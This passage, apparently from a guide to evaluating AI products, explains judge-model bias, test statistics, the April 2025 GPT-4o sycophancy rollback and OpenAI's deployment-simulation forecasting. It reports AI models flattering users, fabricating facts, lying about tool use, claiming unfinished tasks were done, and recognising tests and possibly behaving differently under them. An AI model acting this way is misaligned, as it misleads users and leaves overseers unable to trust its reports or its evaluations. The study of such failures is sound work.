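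AI judges are also biased toward replies from their own family of models, a bias Commey puts at 10 to 25 percent. He recommends a judge from a different family than the product's model. A second judge can also audit the first. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer, and Kelly and colleagues then had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 review those marked wrong. It flagged only 3 percent of those as possibly correct. This suggests the first judge was not too harsh, but the audit did not cover answers marked correct, so it could not show whether the judge was too lenient.

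Graders can also score an answer too highly because it sounds confident. They may prefer "You can definitely return it" to "You can probably return it, but check the purchase date", even when the second reply is more accurate. The rubric should therefore give credit for admitting real doubt.

### How often a judge contradicts itself

Judges are language models, so they can give different verdicts on the same reply. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models judge the same material ten times at temperature zero. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict between runs about 5 percent of the time overall, and about 40 percent of the time on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10 percent.

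Most of this noise cancelled out in the overall rankings, and Gemini picked the same top models in all ten runs. Switching judges made more difference. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other. The expected model won every run with Gemini as the judge in 12 of those pairs, but it won with every judge in only 8. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) similarly found that a judge agreed with itself 86 percent of the time, while different judges agreed only 76 percent of the time.

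Grading the same answer several times can show that a criterion is unclear. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 reports by AI agents that had left work unfinished. It judged each report eight times and reached the same verdict every time for 91 percent of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether an agent had claimed to have finished or had only failed to mention the unfinished work. Defining the criterion more clearly might settle such cases better than collecting more verdicts.

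Changing the rubric can shift an AI judge's scores more than rerunning the judge with the same rubric. In the study by Gerek and colleagues, 4.8 percent of verdicts on individual criteria differed across five runs with the same rubric. Writing a new rubric for the same task made the scores vary about four times as much. Letting the judge reason for longer made it less consistent, with 6.9 percent of verdicts differing, and used about ten times as many tokens. A team that compares two versions of a product should therefore grade both with the same rubric and the same judge settings.

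An AI judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, but also the most biased towards one position. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B gave the same score every time to 97 percent of replies, but its scores on mathematics barely correlated with people's (0.03).

A more capable judge can't detect a fault that doesn't show in the replies. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) altered parts of AI products and found that GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1 percent of the replies, compared with 88.6 percent for simple rules, largely because many replies were still correct. The higher acceptance rate does not mean that stronger judges miss more wrong answers.

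### Correcting a measured failure rate

If the team knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the failure rate the judge reports. Suppose the judge catches 80 percent of bad replies, which is its sensitivity, and clears 95 percent of good ones, which is its specificity. It flags 8 percent of the refund assistant's replies. Some flags are false alarms and some bad replies escape, so the true failure rate is

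(flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4 percent.

Of 1,000 replies, 40 are bad, and the judge flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 good replies, or 5 percent. In total it flags 80 replies, or 8 percent, and most of those flags are false alarms.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which comes from a 1978 method for imperfect diagnostic tests. They also show how to calculate a margin of error that allows for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. If the judge graded 2,000 replies, and the shop estimated the judge's accuracy from 200 good and 100 bad replies labelled by staff, the corrected rate of 4 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to about 8 percent.

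Most of that uncertainty comes from false alarms. If the judge passes 93 percent of good replies instead of 95 percent, the corrected failure rate falls from 4 to 1.4 percent. Labelling 1,000 good replies instead of 200 would narrow the interval to roughly 2 to 6 percent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling a small sample first and using it to decide which kind of reply needs more labels.

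The correction can fail badly when a team compares two versions of a product. Suppose the old assistant fails on 4 percent of questions and the new one on 6 percent. The new one writes more smoothly, so the judge catches only 50 percent of its failures, compared with 80 percent of the old one's. The judge also wrongly flags 5 percent of good replies from both versions, so in total it flags 8 percent of the old replies and 7.7 percent of the new ones. If the team corrects both figures with the accuracy it measured on old replies, the new version appears to fail only 3.6 percent of the time and looks better than the old one, although it is worse.

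This also happened in a real test reported in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), where models graded other models' answers to exam questions in several subjects. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores using the judge's accuracy on only one of them reversed the result, with apparently high confidence. Fiedler recommends labelling some replies from each model to check whether the judge is equally accurate on both. If the judge is barely better than chance, the division in the formula magnifies small errors, and the team should look for a better judge.

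### How many answers to test

A small test gives an imprecise pass rate even if every answer is graded correctly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a pass rate *s* on *n* independent questions as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), and a 95 percent confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the assistant passes 90 of 100 questions, the interval runs from 84 to 96 percent, and if it passes 360 of 400, from 87 to 93 percent. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions.

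That formula doesn't work when no replies fail, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* replies pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which is about 3/*n* for small rates. After 300 replies with no failures, the true rate could be as high as 1 percent, which would mean 100 bad replies in 10,000 conversations.

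Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for those effects. If a judge catches only 80 percent of failures, 300 clean replies count as about 240, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 percent to 1.25 percent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* also applies the rule to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 questions concerned faulty goods, the failure rate on those questions could be as high as 10 percent.

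The number of clean replies needed depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe and thinks releasing an unsafe one is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator would need at least 915 clean tests to rule out a harm rate of 1 percent, 9,204 for 0.1 percent and more than 92,000 for 0.01 percent. A company can manage 915 tests, but few could pay people to grade more than 92,000. Replaying real traffic can reveal rarer failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a sample of about 700,000 made it possible to detect new kinds of failure at rates of about 0.003 percent.

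### Why related questions count for less

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Suppose the team covers 30 points of the returns policy with ten paraphrases each. If the assistant answers one paraphrase of a point correctly, it will probably answer the others correctly too, so the tenth adds little information. In the extreme case, where all ten always pass or fail together, 300 clean replies provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

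Most real cases fall in between. If questions come in equal groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent questions is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten paraphrases per point and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 300 questions count as about 55 independent ones.

Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for which questions shared a passage made the standard error about three times as large, so the whole set was only as informative as roughly 1,000 independent questions. The same kind of adjustment nearly doubled the standard error on a mathematics test with each problem translated into ten languages. Kelly and colleagues similarly treated each family of four related questions as a unit when they calculated confidence intervals.

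Asking each question several times is necessary for measuring pass^k, the chance that every attempt succeeds, but it can't replace new questions. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Compared with one attempt per question, two attempts cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and six cut it by five ninths. Unlimited attempts could cut it by only two thirds, because the rest depends on which questions the team happened to choose. He also advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, since that tests the model in a setting customers won't encounter.

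### Testing whether a change broke something

Because a regression test reuses the same questions, the team can compare the old and new versions one question at a time. Suppose the shop changes its system prompt and runs 500 questions before and after. The new prompt fixes 30 replies that used to fail and breaks 18 that used to pass. In total, 12 more replies pass, which raises the pass rate by 2.4 percentage points.

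The other 452 results did not change, so they provide no evidence about which version is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 48 that did. If the prompt had no real effect, fixes and breaks would be equally likely. The test divides the square of their difference by their total, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) sets out:

(30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 3

This gives a *p*-value of about 0.08, meaning that a prompt with no real effect would produce a split at least this uneven about 8 percent of the time. An exact calculation gives 11 percent. Both figures are above the usual 5 percent threshold, so the gain could be due to chance. If the true gain were 2.4 points and changes were as common as in this test, the shop would need about 1,300 questions for an 80 percent chance of confirming the gain.

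A much smaller test can be enough if the changes mostly go one way. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 questions, where eight fixes and one break give an exact *p*-value of about 0.04.

A test needs fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones. Across 40 pairs of models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as one that ignored the pairing. For tests without pairing, Commey suggests 400 to 600 questions per version to detect a difference of 5 points when the pass rate is around 90 percent. Near 50 percent, where results vary more, the same formula gives about 1,560.

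In Commey's prompt experiment, generic rules cut one model's score on document questions from 26 of 30 to 9. Only four replies had failed beforehand, so the rules could have fixed at most four. If they fixed all four, they broke 21. Even that split would have a *p*-value of about 0.001, so chance is a poor explanation. The other model's rise from 19 to 22 is weak evidence that the rules helped, because even if they fixed three replies and broke none, the *p*-value would be 0.25.

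He also tried guidance that told the models to keep to their sources. Scores on the document questions still fell, from 26 to 21 and from 19 to 16, although chance could explain drops of this size. Half of the questions came from templates based on the other half, so the set contained less information than 30 independent questions would.

Some replies change even when the prompt stays the same. The team can count them by running the old version twice. If 40 results differ between those two runs, most of the 48 changes seen with the new prompt may be noise.

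Trying many prompts also makes it more likely that one will look better by luck. If the shop tests 20 prompts that make no difference, there is up to a 40 percent chance that at least one will appear significantly better. The team should confirm the winning prompt on questions it has not used before.

Whatever the *p*-value, somebody should read the 18 broken replies, since one of them might be dangerous even though the average went up.

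### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Millions of users will ask questions far stranger than any in a test of 1,000. The simplest way to forecast failures is to multiply the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a million queries would produce 1,000 failures. But if the test found no failures, the forecast is zero for any number of queries.

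In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a test with no failures by estimating each question's probability of producing a harmful reply. A question might produce one only once in 10,000 attempts, so a single attempt would almost certainly miss it. The team, mostly from Anthropic, then looks at how this probability rises among the riskiest questions.

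Suppose the riskiest question in a typical set of 100 has a 1 in 10⁵ chance of a harmful reply, and the riskiest in a set of 1,000 has a 1 in 10³ chance. Ten times as many questions multiplied the exponent by 0.6, from 5 to 3. The method assumes that this pattern continues, so the exponent would be 1.8 for 10,000 questions, or a chance of about 1 in 63, and 1.08 for 100,000, or about 1 in 12. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten riskiest questions in the test.

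Researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the probability that the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 questions would draw out such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, and it was too low 34 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to warn a company that a clean test may have missed a serious problem, but not to promise customers a particular failure rate.

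The method is also hard for a small company to use. In most experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the model's token probabilities. A company that rents its model may not have access to these probabilities, and would have to ask each question thousands of times instead.

The forecasts also assume that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the test contains. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves that forecasts can be far too low if the test lacks a rare kind of question that users ask. On real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasts of how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word were too low for all eleven models. The paper proposes training models to fail in ways that are easier to forecast, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two small experiments. A shop can't retrain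 a rented model, but it can look for missing kinds of questions. If the refund assistant's test questions all date from the summer, there may be none about Christmas presents, and no forecast based on them will predict what happens in January.

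## Do tests before release predict behaviour after release?

A company can check its forecasts only by measuring what the product does once people use it. OpenAI has published both its forecasts and the outcomes in two cases. The first was an update to ChatGPT that passed its tests and then failed after release. The second was a later study of how well OpenAI could forecast its models' misbehaviour.

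### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and OpenAI had already given it several major updates. For each update, OpenAI trained the model on examples of good replies and then used reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

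The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. A week after the release, OpenAI said that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

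Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and staff who knew the model well did "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress. A small A/B test recorded users' ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies, and how much they used the product.

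The offline results generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI had tried a handful of versions on users. Users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too much.

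The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model was "slightly off" but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. According to both accounts, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and launched the update because users seemed to like it.

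The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

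### Why users' approval was misleading

The A/B test may have measured people's preferences accurately, but OpenAI mistakenly treated those preferences as evidence that the update was good for users. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments in which people who used a sycophantic AI became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They were also more likely to say they would use it again. Return visits can therefore rise even when a product is doing harm.

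Suppose 100 customers ask each version of the refund assistant about goods they bought more than 30 days ago. The old version tells them they are too late, and 30 give it a thumbs-up. The new version replies, "I'm sure the shop can sort something out for you," and 70 give it a thumbs-up. The new version wins a three-day A/B test, but the next week staff refuse refunds to all 100 customers who used it. A larger test would only make the shop more confident in the wrong conclusion, because customers would still rate the reply before they were refused.

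To find the fault, the shop would have to grade a random sample of both versions' replies against the policy, or wait to see how many customers complain after visiting. An A/B test can include either measure, but it covers only the outcomes the company chooses to record. OpenAI later admitted that its test had lacked the right signals for sycophancy.

### What became of the promised changes

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to vibe checks, add sycophancy tests, announce even subtle updates, and in some cases let volunteers try a version before release.

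OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, gives offline sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, a 64 percent reduction. OpenAI also graded a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69 percent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less common among paying users. The offline test therefore predicted the improvement fairly well. However, OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as a reward. If the same kind of grader produced that score and both sets of results, the model may have learned to avoid only what that grader counts as sycophancy.

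In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 for users in distress and added a test of emotional reliance (*Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, 2025). In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about emotional reliance, although the drop could be due to chance. But when OpenAI tried the model on real users, it saw no increase in bad replies. In the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI promised to investigate the difference and keep monitoring after launch.

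OpenAI has also widened its testing before release. It collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners for GPT-5.5, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). This resembles the volunteer trial it promised, though these partners may use a model differently from the public.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would now hold back a popular version because its testers disliked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The company says that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return because the product is useful. Published test scores can't show whether OpenAI would put testers' concerns ahead of user growth. A better release process also wouldn't remove the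 models' underlying tendency toward sycophancy. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing it would take more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation relies less than most offline tests on guessing what users will ask, because it reuses what they have already asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes five steps:

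1. The company picks user messages at random from recent conversations. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest. The shop might keep a customer's question about returning a kettle, the old assistant's reply, and her next message, "but i only opened the box".
2. The unreleased version writes the next reply.
3. Software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
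4. A model judge checks every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. If 30 of 100,000 replies invent a rule, the forecast for invented rules is 30 per 100,000.
5. After release, the same judge, with the same instructions, checks a sample of real replies, and the company compares the two rates.

The OpenAI team applied this method to four reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The team used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing details that could identify users. The judge looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or badly handled conversations, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concerned deception, such as lying about what a tool had found.

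The study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so even the rates measured after release describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The team compared its method, deployment simulation, with "challenging prompts", a set of real messages that had provoked failures in earlier models and covered nine categories of harmful content. Across three releases, the measured rate for one of these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92 percent), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54 percent). When the team included categories that the prompts did not cover, deployment simulation got the direction right for 84 percent of changes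 that large.

The gap between 92 and 54 percent rests on few cases. The challenging prompts got six cases wrong. Three of these were about extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts predicted no change. Deployment simulation got five of the six right, and it got no case wrong that the prompts got right. If the two methods were equally good, a split that uneven would occur about 6 percent of the time. The result favours deployment simulation but doesn't prove that it would keep such a large lead.

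OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also reports forecasts of the rates themselves. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 of the measured rate. For a measured rate of 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast between about 6.7 and 15. On a logarithmic scale, forecasts and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and measured rates, but assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it was in GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87.

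The team had predicted that its forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat this assumption of no change, but overall they did not. They were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, though their average score was no better. Deployment simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and further off in 6 of the 9 that changed less. Large changes matter most to a company deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows beforehand which categories will change, so the company would also have to act on forecasts that turn out to be less accurate than assuming no change.

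The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as differences in the software used to generate replies. When the team removed the effect of those differences, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the suspected main cause.

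The search for unlisted misbehaviour had a more encouraging result. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found that its automated audit would have caught it before release. However, this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common in that model.

The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts in March 2026, before the launch, then improved its method and registered new ones in April, after the launch. Nobody on the team looked at the results until the day after registering the April forecasts, so hindsight could not have shaped them. But the March forecasts beat the challenging prompts by a margin that chance could easily explain, so the evidence that the method works before release is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

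### Forecasting false statements

Seven of the 20 categories involve telling users something false or misleading. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Claiming to have finished a task or answered a question | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
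| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49 | 15 | 35 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 2 | 35 |

The rate of lying about tools roughly tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose by a fifth. In five of the seven categories, GPT-5.2's old rate predicted the newer model's rate better than the simulation did.

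None of the categories covers ordinary hallucination, because the judge counted a fact as fabricated only if the model's reasoning indicated that it was untrue. If the refund assistant misread the policy and told a customer she had 60 days, the reply would not count. A company could add a category for such mistakes, but the judge would need the policy, and for general questions it would need a reliable source for each claim. The published results do not show how accurate forecasts for that category would be.

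The study also had no category for sycophancy, so it can't show whether deployment simulation would have stopped the GPT-4o update. The closest category was encouraging emotional reliance, for which the forecast was 11 cases per 100,000, about a third of the measured rate of 32.

OpenAI now uses the method in real releases, but has warned that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. Its simulation of GPT-5.5 suggested that fabricated facts would become more common, but the company suspected that removing personal details from old conversations had caused false alarms. A forecast is hard to act on if the company can't tell whether the model is worse or the simulation is faulty.

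### Models can recognise tests

Replaying real conversations also makes a test look less like a test. The OpenAI team gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it to label each one as real use or a test. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. The format often revealed that a transcript was a test, for example when a question read like an exam question. In many of the real conversations it mislabelled, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

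A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, so the team also searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was being tested. These appeared in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of transcripts from tests designed to reveal deception or cheating, depending on the test, and in 0.018 percent of transcripts from real use.

Tests may be poor predictors of behaviour after release if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A tester might write, "I purchased a lamp 35 days ago. Am I eligible for a refund under the policy?" A real customer might type, "lamp broke can i get my money back". If the refund assistant recognises the tester's message as a test and checks the policy more carefully, the pass rate will be too high. The pass rate could also be too low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) points out that a model may act carelessly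 because it believes nothing in the test is real.

It is uncertain how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts results. When a second model read GPT-5.2's reasoning, it judged that thoughts about being tested had influenced decisions more often in the deception and cheating tests than in simulated use. But this is an interpretation of the reasoning and doesn't establish cause and effect. The standard tests were also mostly programming tasks, exams and situations designed to tempt the model to misbehave. If a shop took its test questions from customers' emails, the model would probably recognise them as tests less often. The shop could check this by asking the model to sort the test questions from real messages.

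A model may also recognise that a replayed task is a test. In September 2026, OpenAI reported replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 2.8 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original conversations. Astra received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The difference was about 57 percent when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had mentioned being tested, so stated awareness does not seem to explain the improvement, though a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

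Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, was more cautious. It found references to being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of its samples of Astra's reasoning, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

### Replaying conversations that involve tools

Replay is harder when a product can take actions. If the refund assistant can issue refunds, the shop can't let an untested version issue real ones. It also can't reuse the old tool results, because the new version may look up a different order.

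OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. It tested this on about 120,000 coding conversations from its own staff, then showed a judge pairs of real and simulated endings. At first, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a record of past tool responses, and read-only access to live systems. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 42.6 percent.

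A shop could build a simpler version of this. The new assistant could look up the right purchase in a copy of the order database from the day of each conversation, and a fake refund button would record any refunds the assistant tried to issue.

### What outsiders can learn from public conversations

Journalists, academics and regulators usually cannot see users' private conversations with a company's models, so the OpenAI team tested whether WildChat could be used instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats.

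The team replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer models. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Outsiders could use this method to look for large problems, but it is not accurate enough to choose between similar products.

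In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) picked out six categories that they considered most relevant to models acting as agents, including fabricating facts, lying about tools and concealing uncertainty. Forecast errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. One likely reason is that the old conversations were short and simple, and about two thirds had no more than two messages from the user.

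Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the judge used to decide whether a falsehood was deliberate. Without that reasoning, the average error for the deception-related categories rose slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Public conversations let anyone test different companies' models on the same questions. Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies this way, and their ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's testing tool. They used an OpenAI model as the judge, which might have biased the results towards OpenAI's models. Using a different judge barely changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

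None of this research used a small company's product. The shop's own past conversations should suit its tests better than WildChat, if customers have agreed to that use, but the shop may not have enough of them. By the 3/*n* rule, even if 2,000 replies contained no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.15 percent. A shop with no earlier chatbot would have to start with its helpline emails, and people may write differently to a machine.

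### Staged rollout, monitoring and rollback

OpenAI says deployment simulation cannot reliably measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Because the method replays old messages, it also won't show what people ask after a new feature or a major news event. A company still needs to limit the damage from faults that the tests miss.

A staged rollout would have exposed fewer people to the GPT-4o update. If OpenAI had given it to 1 percent of users that weekend, the flattery would have reached at most about 5 million of its 500 million weekly users. But a staged rollout might not have been enough, because OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group and decided to go ahead based on the results.

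The company therefore has to decide in advance what it will measure and what result will stop the rollout. The shop could give the new assistant to 5 percent of customers, have staff read 100 of its replies a day, chosen at random, and stop if any reply promises a refund that the policy forbids. If 1 percent of replies contain such a promise, staff have a 63 percent chance of reading one on the first day and a 95 percent chance by the end of the third.

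In monitoring after release, as in testing before it, people mainly find the problems they look for. In March 2025, a month before the update, OpenAI's leaders began receiving strange emails from users who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Its investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress. OpenAI now also searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

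Even an accurate measurement can be hard to interpret. In the deployment simulation study, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. If the refund assistant makes more mistakes in the week after an update, the shop should compare it with the old version in that same week, since both would handle the same rush of Christmas returns.

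OpenAI also tests new models on conversations in which users flagged factual errors, to see whether the models repeat those errors. On this set, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. But GPT-5.5 made more claims per reply, so its replies contained an error only 3 percent less often, and a customer who relies on the whole reply would hardly notice the improvement.

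Rollback works only if there is a good version to return to. OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March, and said users now had a model with more balanced behaviour. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and these included GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

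The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so withdrawing it could not have prevented most of the harm if the older versions contributed. A company should therefore test the version it plans to fall back on, although these cases do not prove that sycophancy caused the crises.

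A shop that restores its old system prompt and policy file may not get the old behaviour back if its supplier has since replaced the model.

### Does only real use reveal some faults?

OpenAI argues, with good support, that evaluations will never catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems. The company says it had not fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so its testers could hardly have given that use the right weight. Some effects also take time to appear. In a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Their troubles may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it, but neither an A/B test of a few days nor a replay of single messages could have shown the pattern.

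The objection is that users then bear the risk of an experiment they may not know about. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the GPT-4o update and that its release notes contained too little about the changes.

The fault in GPT-4o could also have been found before release. A researcher had described the danger of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's guidelines required its models to avoid sycophancy, and its testers had noticed something wrong. Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research at OpenAI, said the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

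The argument from real use therefore supports watching a product closely after release, but not skipping a test the company could have run beforehand. It is also more persuasive when the company can repair the harm. The shop could tell customers that its new assistant is on trial and honour any refund the assistant wrongly promises, so that the shop pays for the mistakes its testers missed. A company has no comparable way to repair the harm if its chatbot responds badly to someone who asks about suicide.

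## What do users, regulators and courts object to?

A chatbot's wrong answers often harm someone other than the company that released it. Business owners in New York had good reason to believe a chatbot on the city's own website, just as shoppers have good reason to believe a shop about its own returns policy. Users also object to having to check everything themselves, since a refund assistant saves customers no effort if they have to read the policy to confirm its answer.

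Some of the people harmed never used the product. If a chatbot confuses a doctor with another doctor who was convicted of a crime, the first doctor has not agreed to any terms of use or seen a warning. Parents and state officials complain that companies offer chatbots to children and people in distress, who may be unable to judge the replies. Critics such as Julia Stoyanovich also object to companies testing products on the public. The usual defence is that early users get something useful in return. That is reasonable when people know they are trying an unfinished product, but it does not apply to people who never used it, such as the doctor.

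### Moffatt v. Air Canada

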